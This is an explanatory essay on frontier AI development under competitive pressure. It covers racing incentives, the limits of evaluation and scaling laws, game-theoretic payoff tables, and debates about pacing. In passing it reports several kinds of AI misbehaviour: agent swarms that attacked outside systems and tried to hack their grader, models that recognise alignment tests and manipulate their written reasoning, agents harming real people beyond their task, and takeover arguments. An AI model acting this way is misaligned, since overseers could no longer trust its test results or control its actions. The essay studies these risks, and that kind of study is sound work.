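# Scientific conduct and responsibility in frontier AI development under competitive pressure

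## Who is racing, and where does speed compete with care?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), xAI and Meta. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have trailed them by anywhere from about two months to a year since late 2024. The models read and write text and code, and increasingly they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The leaders of several of these companies expect the technology to cure diseases and make the world far richer. They also warn that humans could lose control of it, and they continue competing to build it.

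In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, one of the competitors, describes a "multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which advances outpace anyone's understanding of the technology. Commercially, companies compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 three of the main companies were heading for stock-market listings, and that Anthropic had just passed OpenAI as the most valuable of them, at $965 billion. A company about to sell its shares has an obvious reason to keep its model from looking worse than a competitor's.

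States compete too, chiefly the United States and China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a company that declines to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast is reckless. A rule that slowed every American company equally would relieve much of the commercial pressure but not the geopolitical pressure.

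Amodei calls the danger a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut back on safety one after another because each fears falling behind. Anthropic was founded in the hope of a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes the others to match it.

### How a model is made, and what haste can cut

Capability research makes models more able, for example by finding a training recipe that reaches the same coding score with half the computing power. Safety research gets models to behave as intended and resist misuse, and helps people understand them. One example is working out why a model reports that its code passed a test it never ran, and training it to stop. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions faithfully is also a better product. But they draw on the same staff, time and chips ("compute"), so putting more of these into advancing capabilities quickly leaves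 less for safety.

Developers start building a model by pretraining it, which means feeding an enormous body of text and code through a neural network that learns by predicting what comes next. This occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months and produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards its developer put around it. To protect the weights, the developer has to limit who can access which machines and check what leaves the network, which slows researchers down. A developer in a hurry will therefore be tempted to skimp on security, but it may then lose its lead to a rival that steals the weights.

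Further training turns the raw network into something people can use. Trainers show it examples of good answers, then an automatic grader scores its attempts at tasks, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can learn to score well without doing what the task-setter wanted. This is one route to misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses means that its developers did not intend. Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worries about an equally misaligned swarm that is more capable.

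Tracing such behavior to its cause can take many training runs, each with one thing changed, on chips that could otherwise be used to make the next model stronger. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for the research that AI carried out itself. The company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so these figures are on the low side. One week at one company can't show a trend, and nobody knows what the right share would be.

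An outside check on the compute split would have helped. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had planned one during a stay at Anthropic that autumn, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers, including the compute split, to change if developers coordinated on pace, which comes close to conceding that competition influences them.

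The next step is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give the model a programming job that takes a skilled person four hours and see whether it finishes, or leave a password in the test environment and see whether the model uses it. Pressure to move fast affects this step most directly, because a finished model earns nothing while it is being tested. The tests are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so careful testing probably needs more time just as each week of it costs more.

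Outside review also takes time, and it can catch weaknesses that a company's own staff let through. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of model use, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. Hassabis has proposed a standards body, with independent experts on its board, that would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first.

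That window is counted back from release, but by then a model may have been in use inside the company for some time. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one moment, KSL reported. Anthropic screens each action before it takes effect. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents, as Bot Mutiny also reported. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems. Customers don't see how a company oversees its internal use of AI, so the company can reduce that oversight without anyone outside noticing.

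Developers usually release a model to customers with a document on its abilities and risks. Competition works against openness at this stage, because information that lets the public judge a danger may also help rivals catch up. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, for example, covered how much its models were speeding up its own research. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above two plausible.

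Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at a doubling. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

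### Why pace became pressing in 2026

People had been calling for a slowdown since at least 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have gained time but had nothing informative to study. By September 2026, two months after AI company employees published an open letter on the subject, he too was calling for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily halting, so that safety work can keep up.

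His two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. For example, a model might write the training code for the next model, run the experiments and decide what to try after that. Parts of this already happen. In June Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its codebase. When it compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects, Claude's choice of next step matched or beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

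Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from 1% in March. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for some caution. "Led" does not mean that Claude worked alone, as the company says Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence on the overall pace, and it comes from outside the company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that software can grade,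 such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

The estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models have climbed that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. Progress was already fast before then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on its original version of the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024.

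The doubling is uncertain, since other ways of running the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent climb, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Messier work, where nobody can define success in advance, may not have sped up as much. Competition also keeps readers from checking the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". On the other side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the underlying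 pace had hardly changed, but the unreleased models rule that out.

The cause of the speed-up is more contested than the speed-up itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out what this would imply. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each contributed half, doubling total progress while compute grows at its old rate would require methods to improve three times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labor and from compute for experiments. If those two count equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates that the initial speed-up in labor was four to nine times, and is perhaps ten by now, since each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report about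 twelve, but this agreement is weak evidence because METR itself has doubts about surveys of this sort.

Cotra's calculation holds the compute for experiments fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly got much faster would give them more chips to match, and that on this assumption AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments. How much of the acceleration comes from AI matters for what happens next, because better AI can improve AI again almost at once, whereas somebody has to build and power more chips.

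Whatever caused the pace to double, AI capability now advances about twice as far during a month of testing as it did in 2025, so a developer that leaves its procedures unchanged will find them falling behind its models. Anthropic has said that if AI came to run the whole development process, rare cases of misalignment might compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as The Decoder quoted the company in June.

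### The developer's dilemma

Stopping alone may look pointless to a developer that believes all this. In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Fishing fleets are the usual example. A crew that stays in port loses its catch, the others take the fish, and the stock collapses anyway. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument in February 2026, when the company dropped a pledge not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. He said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". In June the company supported a pause, on condition that well-resourced rivals in several countries stop on the same terms. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, while METR's staff were at Anthropic measuring how much the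 company had sped up.

An outsider can read that sequence as hypocrisy, or as the predicament of a company that wants mutual restraint but cannot bring it about by holding back first. Which reading is fairer depends on what any developer, not just Anthropic, should do if it thinks the work is dangerous and expects its rivals to continue.

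## Can advanced AI be developed by careful, step-by-step scientific method?

Suppose a developer is about to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. A careful developer would first write down what it expects, for instance that the new model will finish half of a set of day-long programming tasks and will not use a password without permission. It would then train and test the model under controlled conditions, changing one thing at a time to see its effect. It would work out why the model behaves as it does before starting on the next one. Outsiders would repeat the important tests. If the model did something nobody had predicted, the developer would stop until somebody could explain it.

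Drug companies work under rules roughly like this, registering a trial's goals in advance and comparing the drug with a placebo. Frontier AI developers sometimes do some of these things, and the head of one says he would have preferred to work this way throughout.

### Hassabis's ideal

In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis described what he would have done if he could have "waved a magic wand". He would have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in a research facility something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. The best researchers would have criticized one another's ideas, tested them rigorously and understood each step they took. Hassabis guesses that AGI would have arrived perhaps ten years later. In the meantime,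 the public would have benefited from specialized systems that the researchers split off from the work, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

AlphaFold is a good example of the scientific method working in AI development. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis and Manyika give one of DeepMind's conditions for choosing a scientific problem as a clear objective that a program can maximize or minimize. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out. The organizers of a regular contest then tested it on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, so nobody at DeepMind could have tuned the program to the answers. No comparable set of answers exists for a general-purpose model, because nobody can compile the correct responses to every situation its developers failed to think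 of, and those situations worry people most.

Hassabis says that chatbots ended the plan. He had not expected transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to learn so much from internet text alone. Once they did, companies had a product they could improve with engineering and money. He thinks the competition that followed is probably the most ferocious the technology industry has ever seen.

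Hassabis risks little by saying this now, since he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and runs one of the competitors. Still, he is conceding that his own company builds its most important product in a way he thinks is second best, which chief executives don't usually volunteer. Physicists at CERN had a theory they could use to predict what to look for and roughly how often they should see it. AI researchers in a shared laboratory would still have lacked such a theory, though they would have been under less pressure to proceed without one.

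He still wants the last step to be handled scientifically. Before anyone declares a system to be AGI, he would like an exhaustive search for its flaws. He also suggests training a system on nothing later than 1910 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That would be a clean test of ability, because the examiners know the answer and can be sure the model has never read it, but there is no equally clean test of whether people can trust the system.

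### What developers can predict

Developers make one kind of prediction very well. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to small training runs, that forecasts how far a larger run will reduce the model's average error. That error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues found that if model size and data grow suitably along with compute *C*, the loss *L* follows a simple curve:

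*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. OpenAI used the same approach on GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, its researchers accurately forecast the final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. They made the forecast in advance and then checked it against the result, as the scientific method requires.

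People worry about specific dangerous abilities, which a model's average error may not reveal. If one word in ten million of the text concerns how to make a nerve agent, a model could go from useless to expert on that subject with no noticeable change in the average.

A model's ability to complete whole tasks is also harder to forecast than its loss. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden leap in the model's ability to do the whole task. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. This is encouraging because there may be a smooth trend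 to extrapolate. But a forecaster would need to know which steps a dangerous task involves and how reliably a future model will perform each one. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of coding problems but conceded that other abilities remained hard to predict.

Scaling laws are even less useful for predicting a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. Dispositions depend heavily on the training that follows pretraining, which can have unintended effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began giving malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code and praising the idea of AI ruling over people. Unexpected effects can also be beneficial. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) reports that training a model at the level of its character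 and identity is "surprisingly powerful" and generalizes well. This is good news for Anthropic's models, but the result would have been less surprising if the company had a theory of character training.

### What a test can establish

A developer that can't predict what a model will be like has to find out after building it. Evaluations are much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If a model breaks into a server during a test, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and someone could find a better prompt after release.

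Even a perfect tester can miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. A fault that occurs once in a million actions would almost certainly escape 3,000 trials, yet it would have occurred about a thousand times among the billion actions that Anthropic screened in August. The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful for the cases that matter most, such as a real opportunity for a model to escape its developer's control.

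A good test result is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's trials, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes their test, while a misaligned model that doesn't recognize the test passes 20% of the time. If the misaligned model never recognizes the test, a pass lowers the reviewers' estimate to about 2%. If it recognizes the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.3%. An aligned model may also recognize the test,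 so recognition doesn't prove misalignment, but it does make a pass much weaker evidence of alignment.

OpenAI has acknowledged the problem, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists what the company does besides running fixed tests. It monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehavior. Much of this monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in September that reading this reasoning is becoming less reliable as a monitoring tool, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

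The best remedy would be to study the mechanism as well as the behavior. Interpretability research tries to do this by matching parts of the network to the model's inputs and behavior, or by altering those parts and observing the effect. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he wanted the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan for AI models, and thought researchers were on the right track. He also wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead than these efforts, and that this lack of understanding of our own creations was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A step-by-step method would require developers to understand each step before taking the next, and for years they have moved on without that understanding.

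### Repeating the experiment, and stopping

Outsiders can't repeat a frontier training run because they lack the chips, and developers keep the weights, the data and most of the methods secret. Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning, but they depend on what it chooses to show them. Where Anthropic redacted material that METR saw, other researchers have to rely on METR's account of it. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

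Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how a model became good at designing pathogens might help someone build another such model, whereas publishing a recipe for producing a rare particle harms nobody. Outsiders could still repeat the important tests inside the company without publishing the details. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's three-step plan, who would have employee-like access, might do this, but they could not train a separate copy of the model to see whether it turned out the same way.

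Secrecy also doesn't help a company notice its own mistakes. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In a laboratory this would count as a failure of experimental control, because OpenAI was studying models trained under a condition it didn't know about.

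AISI provides a good recent example of stopping work. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. By the start of October it was ready to resume most of the work. The episode took weeks, and because AISI sells nothing, it lost no customers to rivals.

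In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. OpenAI went on scaling. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view, as of September 2026, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going responsibly at full speed for much longer. That view still allows a good deal more scaling before anyone has to stop.

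### A worst case that physicists could calculate

Haste doesn't fully explain why frontier AI development falls short of good science. The Manhattan Project rushed to build the first atomic bombs because its scientists feared that Germany would get there first. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe did the calculations and concluded that this was extremely unlikely.

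Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to the heated air with the rate at which the air would radiate energy away. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Even on assumptions that favored ignition, they found that the loss was greater at every temperature.

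They could do this because the disaster had a single mechanism and physicists knew most of the laws governing it. Nitrogen also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Even so, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They were right to be modest about such calculations. In 1954 American weapon designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little to a hydrogen bomb's explosion. The explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

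AI has no comparable calculation. The closest equivalent is probably the question of whether AI that improves AI will set off a self-sustaining acceleration, where each gain produces a larger one. But researchers disagree even about how much AI has contributed to the acceleration so far. Even a good answer would tell us only how fast AI will progress, and whether a fast-improving system would also be dangerous depends on its dispositions. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports Hassabis's view that nobody yet knows enough to quantify the risk. People in the field draw very different conclusions from this ignorance.

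### Release as the experiment

OpenAI has long treated step-by-step development as a reason to release models early. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI was more hesitant in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months for fear that people would misuse the largest version. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company's approach changed because it had come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily improving systems and no longer expected a sudden leap. If progress is that smooth, the current model is the best available guide to the next one.

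Learning from public release can work well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The formal tests had looked fine, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Users noticed the problem almost immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A laboratory probably couldn't have learned this as quickly, but the release experimented on hundreds of millions of people who hadn't volunteered.

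Learning by release depends on failures being easy to see and reverse, as the flattery was. If a model behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage, the problem would be hard to see and the damage hard to reverse. Each release must also be a small step, but on a fixed schedule, faster progress makes the steps larger. Some of the worst failures now happen before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so customer feedback would not have caught them.

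Hassabis has objected to this way of learning since at least 2022, when, as Perrigo recalls, he compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". In 2025 he said that developers should deal with the risks ahead of time, because waiting until "after the fact" could be extremely dangerous with a technology this powerful. The release policy was meant to give society time to adjust, but it has probably shortened that time, because every release shows competitors what is possible and what customers will pay for. Hassabis himself traces the race to chatbots.

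### Alchemy and the test that allows no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no series of small steps will be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the field to alchemy, arguing that AI developers have recipes and high hopes but no theory for predicting when a recipe will fail. They add that researchers can develop their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. In their view, the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, because if they fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

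The machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi had already compared his own field to alchemy in a 2017 prize lecture, complaining that colleagues relied on tricks they couldn't explain. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that useful inventions often come before the theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Developers have since conceded much of Rahimi's point. The AI Downside quotes Pachocki describing modern AI as "grown more than designed", and Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same.

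Alchemy is still too harsh a word for AI development, which seems closer to an immature science with a lot of craft in it. Alchemists never made gold, whereas scaling laws yield accurate forecasts and interpretability researchers run experiments on the insides of models. LeCun's comparison is also fair up to a point, since early boilers exploded and killed people, and engineers then built better ones. The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore depends on whether AI developers will be able to learn from failures in the same way.

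The disagreement over whether advanced AI can be developed step by step is about how well evidence from weaker models applies to stronger ones. OpenAI's picture of steady progress suggests that it will apply. On that view, the Hugging Face attack was one of many early tries, frightening but survivable, and developers can learn from each. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model with no prospect of success faces a different choice from one that could win, so a weaker model's good behavior may not show how a stronger one would act.

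Developers could gather some evidence on this by recording, before each training run, how they expect the next model to behave in situations where it might cheat or exceed its permissions, and letting outsiders score the forecasts. If the forecasts repeatedly failed, that would be a strong reason to think Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Repeated success would weaken their case but not refute it, because no earlier model would have had the power to take control.

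Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does show that developers can't rely on trial and error for a step where an error could be final, but it doesn't show that the step would almost certainly be fatal. If nobody can predict what goals a powerful model will have, nobody can be sure that those goals will be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that very few of the goals such a model might end up with leave room for people. The strength of that reply depends on whether training narrows the range of goals in a useful way. Today's evidence on that is mixed, as Betley's malicious coder and Amodei's success with character training illustrate.

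### What extra time is for

Amodei takes a position between these camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. He believes that safe development is possible and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. For that promise to be scientific, the company would have to say in advance which observations would lead it to stop.

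Amodei now bases his case for slowing down on what researchers can learn from current models. In September 2026 he wrote that trying to learn about alignment from the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

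Amodei is surely right that newer models are more instructive. In 2023 there was no swarm of agents trying to hack its own grader for anyone to study. But his comparison with bacteria supports his argument less than he suggests. Biologists learned much of what they know about how genes work from bacteria, and interpretability researchers could likewise have learned basic things from the models of 2023. Companies could also have used a slower start to secure their model weights. By Amodei's own account in 2025, AI was already advancing faster than researchers' understanding of it, and starting more slowly would have left less to catch up on. His argument also needs a limit, because next year's models will be more instructive again and more dangerous to study, so the same reasoning could always justify waiting for better ones.

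The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that slowing down is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after Amodei put figures on it in November, he decided that 85 was nearer the mark. He says the driver has to stop in either case. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing to 50 would shorten it by about 70%, and slowing to 85 by only about 11%. Even the larger reduction helps only if the driver can see the edge from farther away than the car needs to stop. Similarly, how much pacing helps depends on how much warning evaluations can give, and models that recognize tests are making evaluations less reliable. Developers would therefore have to use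 the extra time to work on interpretability and better tests.

A year or two may also be far too short. Lifland writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align AI far smarter than people, even with AI's help. Neither Lifland nor Amodei can derive a number of years from theory, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the risk.

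According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, would pause improvements to frontier AI's algorithms until security and alignment are ready for more. He avoids naming a number. His policy is the closest to what an experimenter would do, since the next step depends on understanding rather than a date. It is also the hardest for a company to adopt alone, because the company would have to tell its investors that it didn't know when work would resume.

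## Why would a developer that values safety cut it?

A developer could agree with Christiano that it should wait for security and alignment to catch up, and still keep going because it expects its rivals to keep going. Game theory is the usual tool for working out when that reasoning holds. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good the result of each combination of choices is for each player. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do.

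Most companies have selfish reasons to be careful even when they have competitors. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list lawsuits, regulation, damage to their reputation and the loss of customers who avoid unsafe products. They think drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because such pressures make a dangerous drug expensive for its maker. AI developers feel these pressures less. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first.

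### Two developers, two choices

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, describes two developers that can each either hold back or race to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the other. With illustrative numbers, both get 0 if neither builds it. If one wins the race and keeps control of its system, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If the winner loses control, the result is a catastrophe and both get −90. A developer that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance.

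If both developers put the chance of losing control at 5%, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving each with −4.5 from the risk of catastrophe. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| 5% chance of losing control | B holds back | B races |
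|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets −4.5, when each could have had 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, starts from the same game in analyzing competition between the United States and China.

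Now suppose both developers put the chance of losing control at 20%, and nothing else changes.

| 20% chance of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A does better by matching what B does. If B holds back, racing would leave A with −10 instead of 0. If B races, holding back would leave A with −26 instead of −18. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. When both developers hold back, neither gains by racing, but if each expects the other to race, both will race and end up with −18 instead of 0.

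The game changes when racing alone stops being worthwhile. That happens when the chance of losing control reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss in a catastrophe. Here the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%. The formula doesn't include the harm from losing to a rival. Fearing a Chinese victory gives a government a stronger reason to race if China races, but in this model it gives no reason to race if China holds back.

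The value of winning is more open to dispute. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a decision-maker might expect the technology to save them from dying of old age. Someone who thinks winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad would race even without competitors, up to a 50% chance of losing control.

The developers may also disagree about the risk of losing control. If A thinks the chance is 20% and B thinks it is 5%, B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is then to race too, so A's greater caution slows neither of them. Such disagreements are likely because nobody can calculate the chance. Evidence that persuaded the less worried developer could do more to slow the race than extra caution from the other.

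Doubts about how much winning is worth can also change the incentive to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because it increases the risk of war and AI takeover and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Racing is still each side's best choice, whatever the other does. They then lower racing alone to 3, since a narrow lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and raise mutual restraint to 5 for what rivals could gain by cooperating. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

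The argument depends heavily on that last increase, which requires rivals to actively work together as well as not race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt with less optimistic assumptions by including the risk of takeover in the payoff for a developer that races alone, because a misaligned system is dangerous even if nobody else was trying to build one.

### How much safety can a leader afford?

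In both tables the chance of losing control is fixed, whereas the usual worry is that competition raises it. Most decisions inside a company are also less stark than racing or holding back, such as whether to spend another two weeks on testing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. Their model has these parts:

- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.
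- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *c* − *s* is the team's score, and the team with the highest score wins.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds losing to another.

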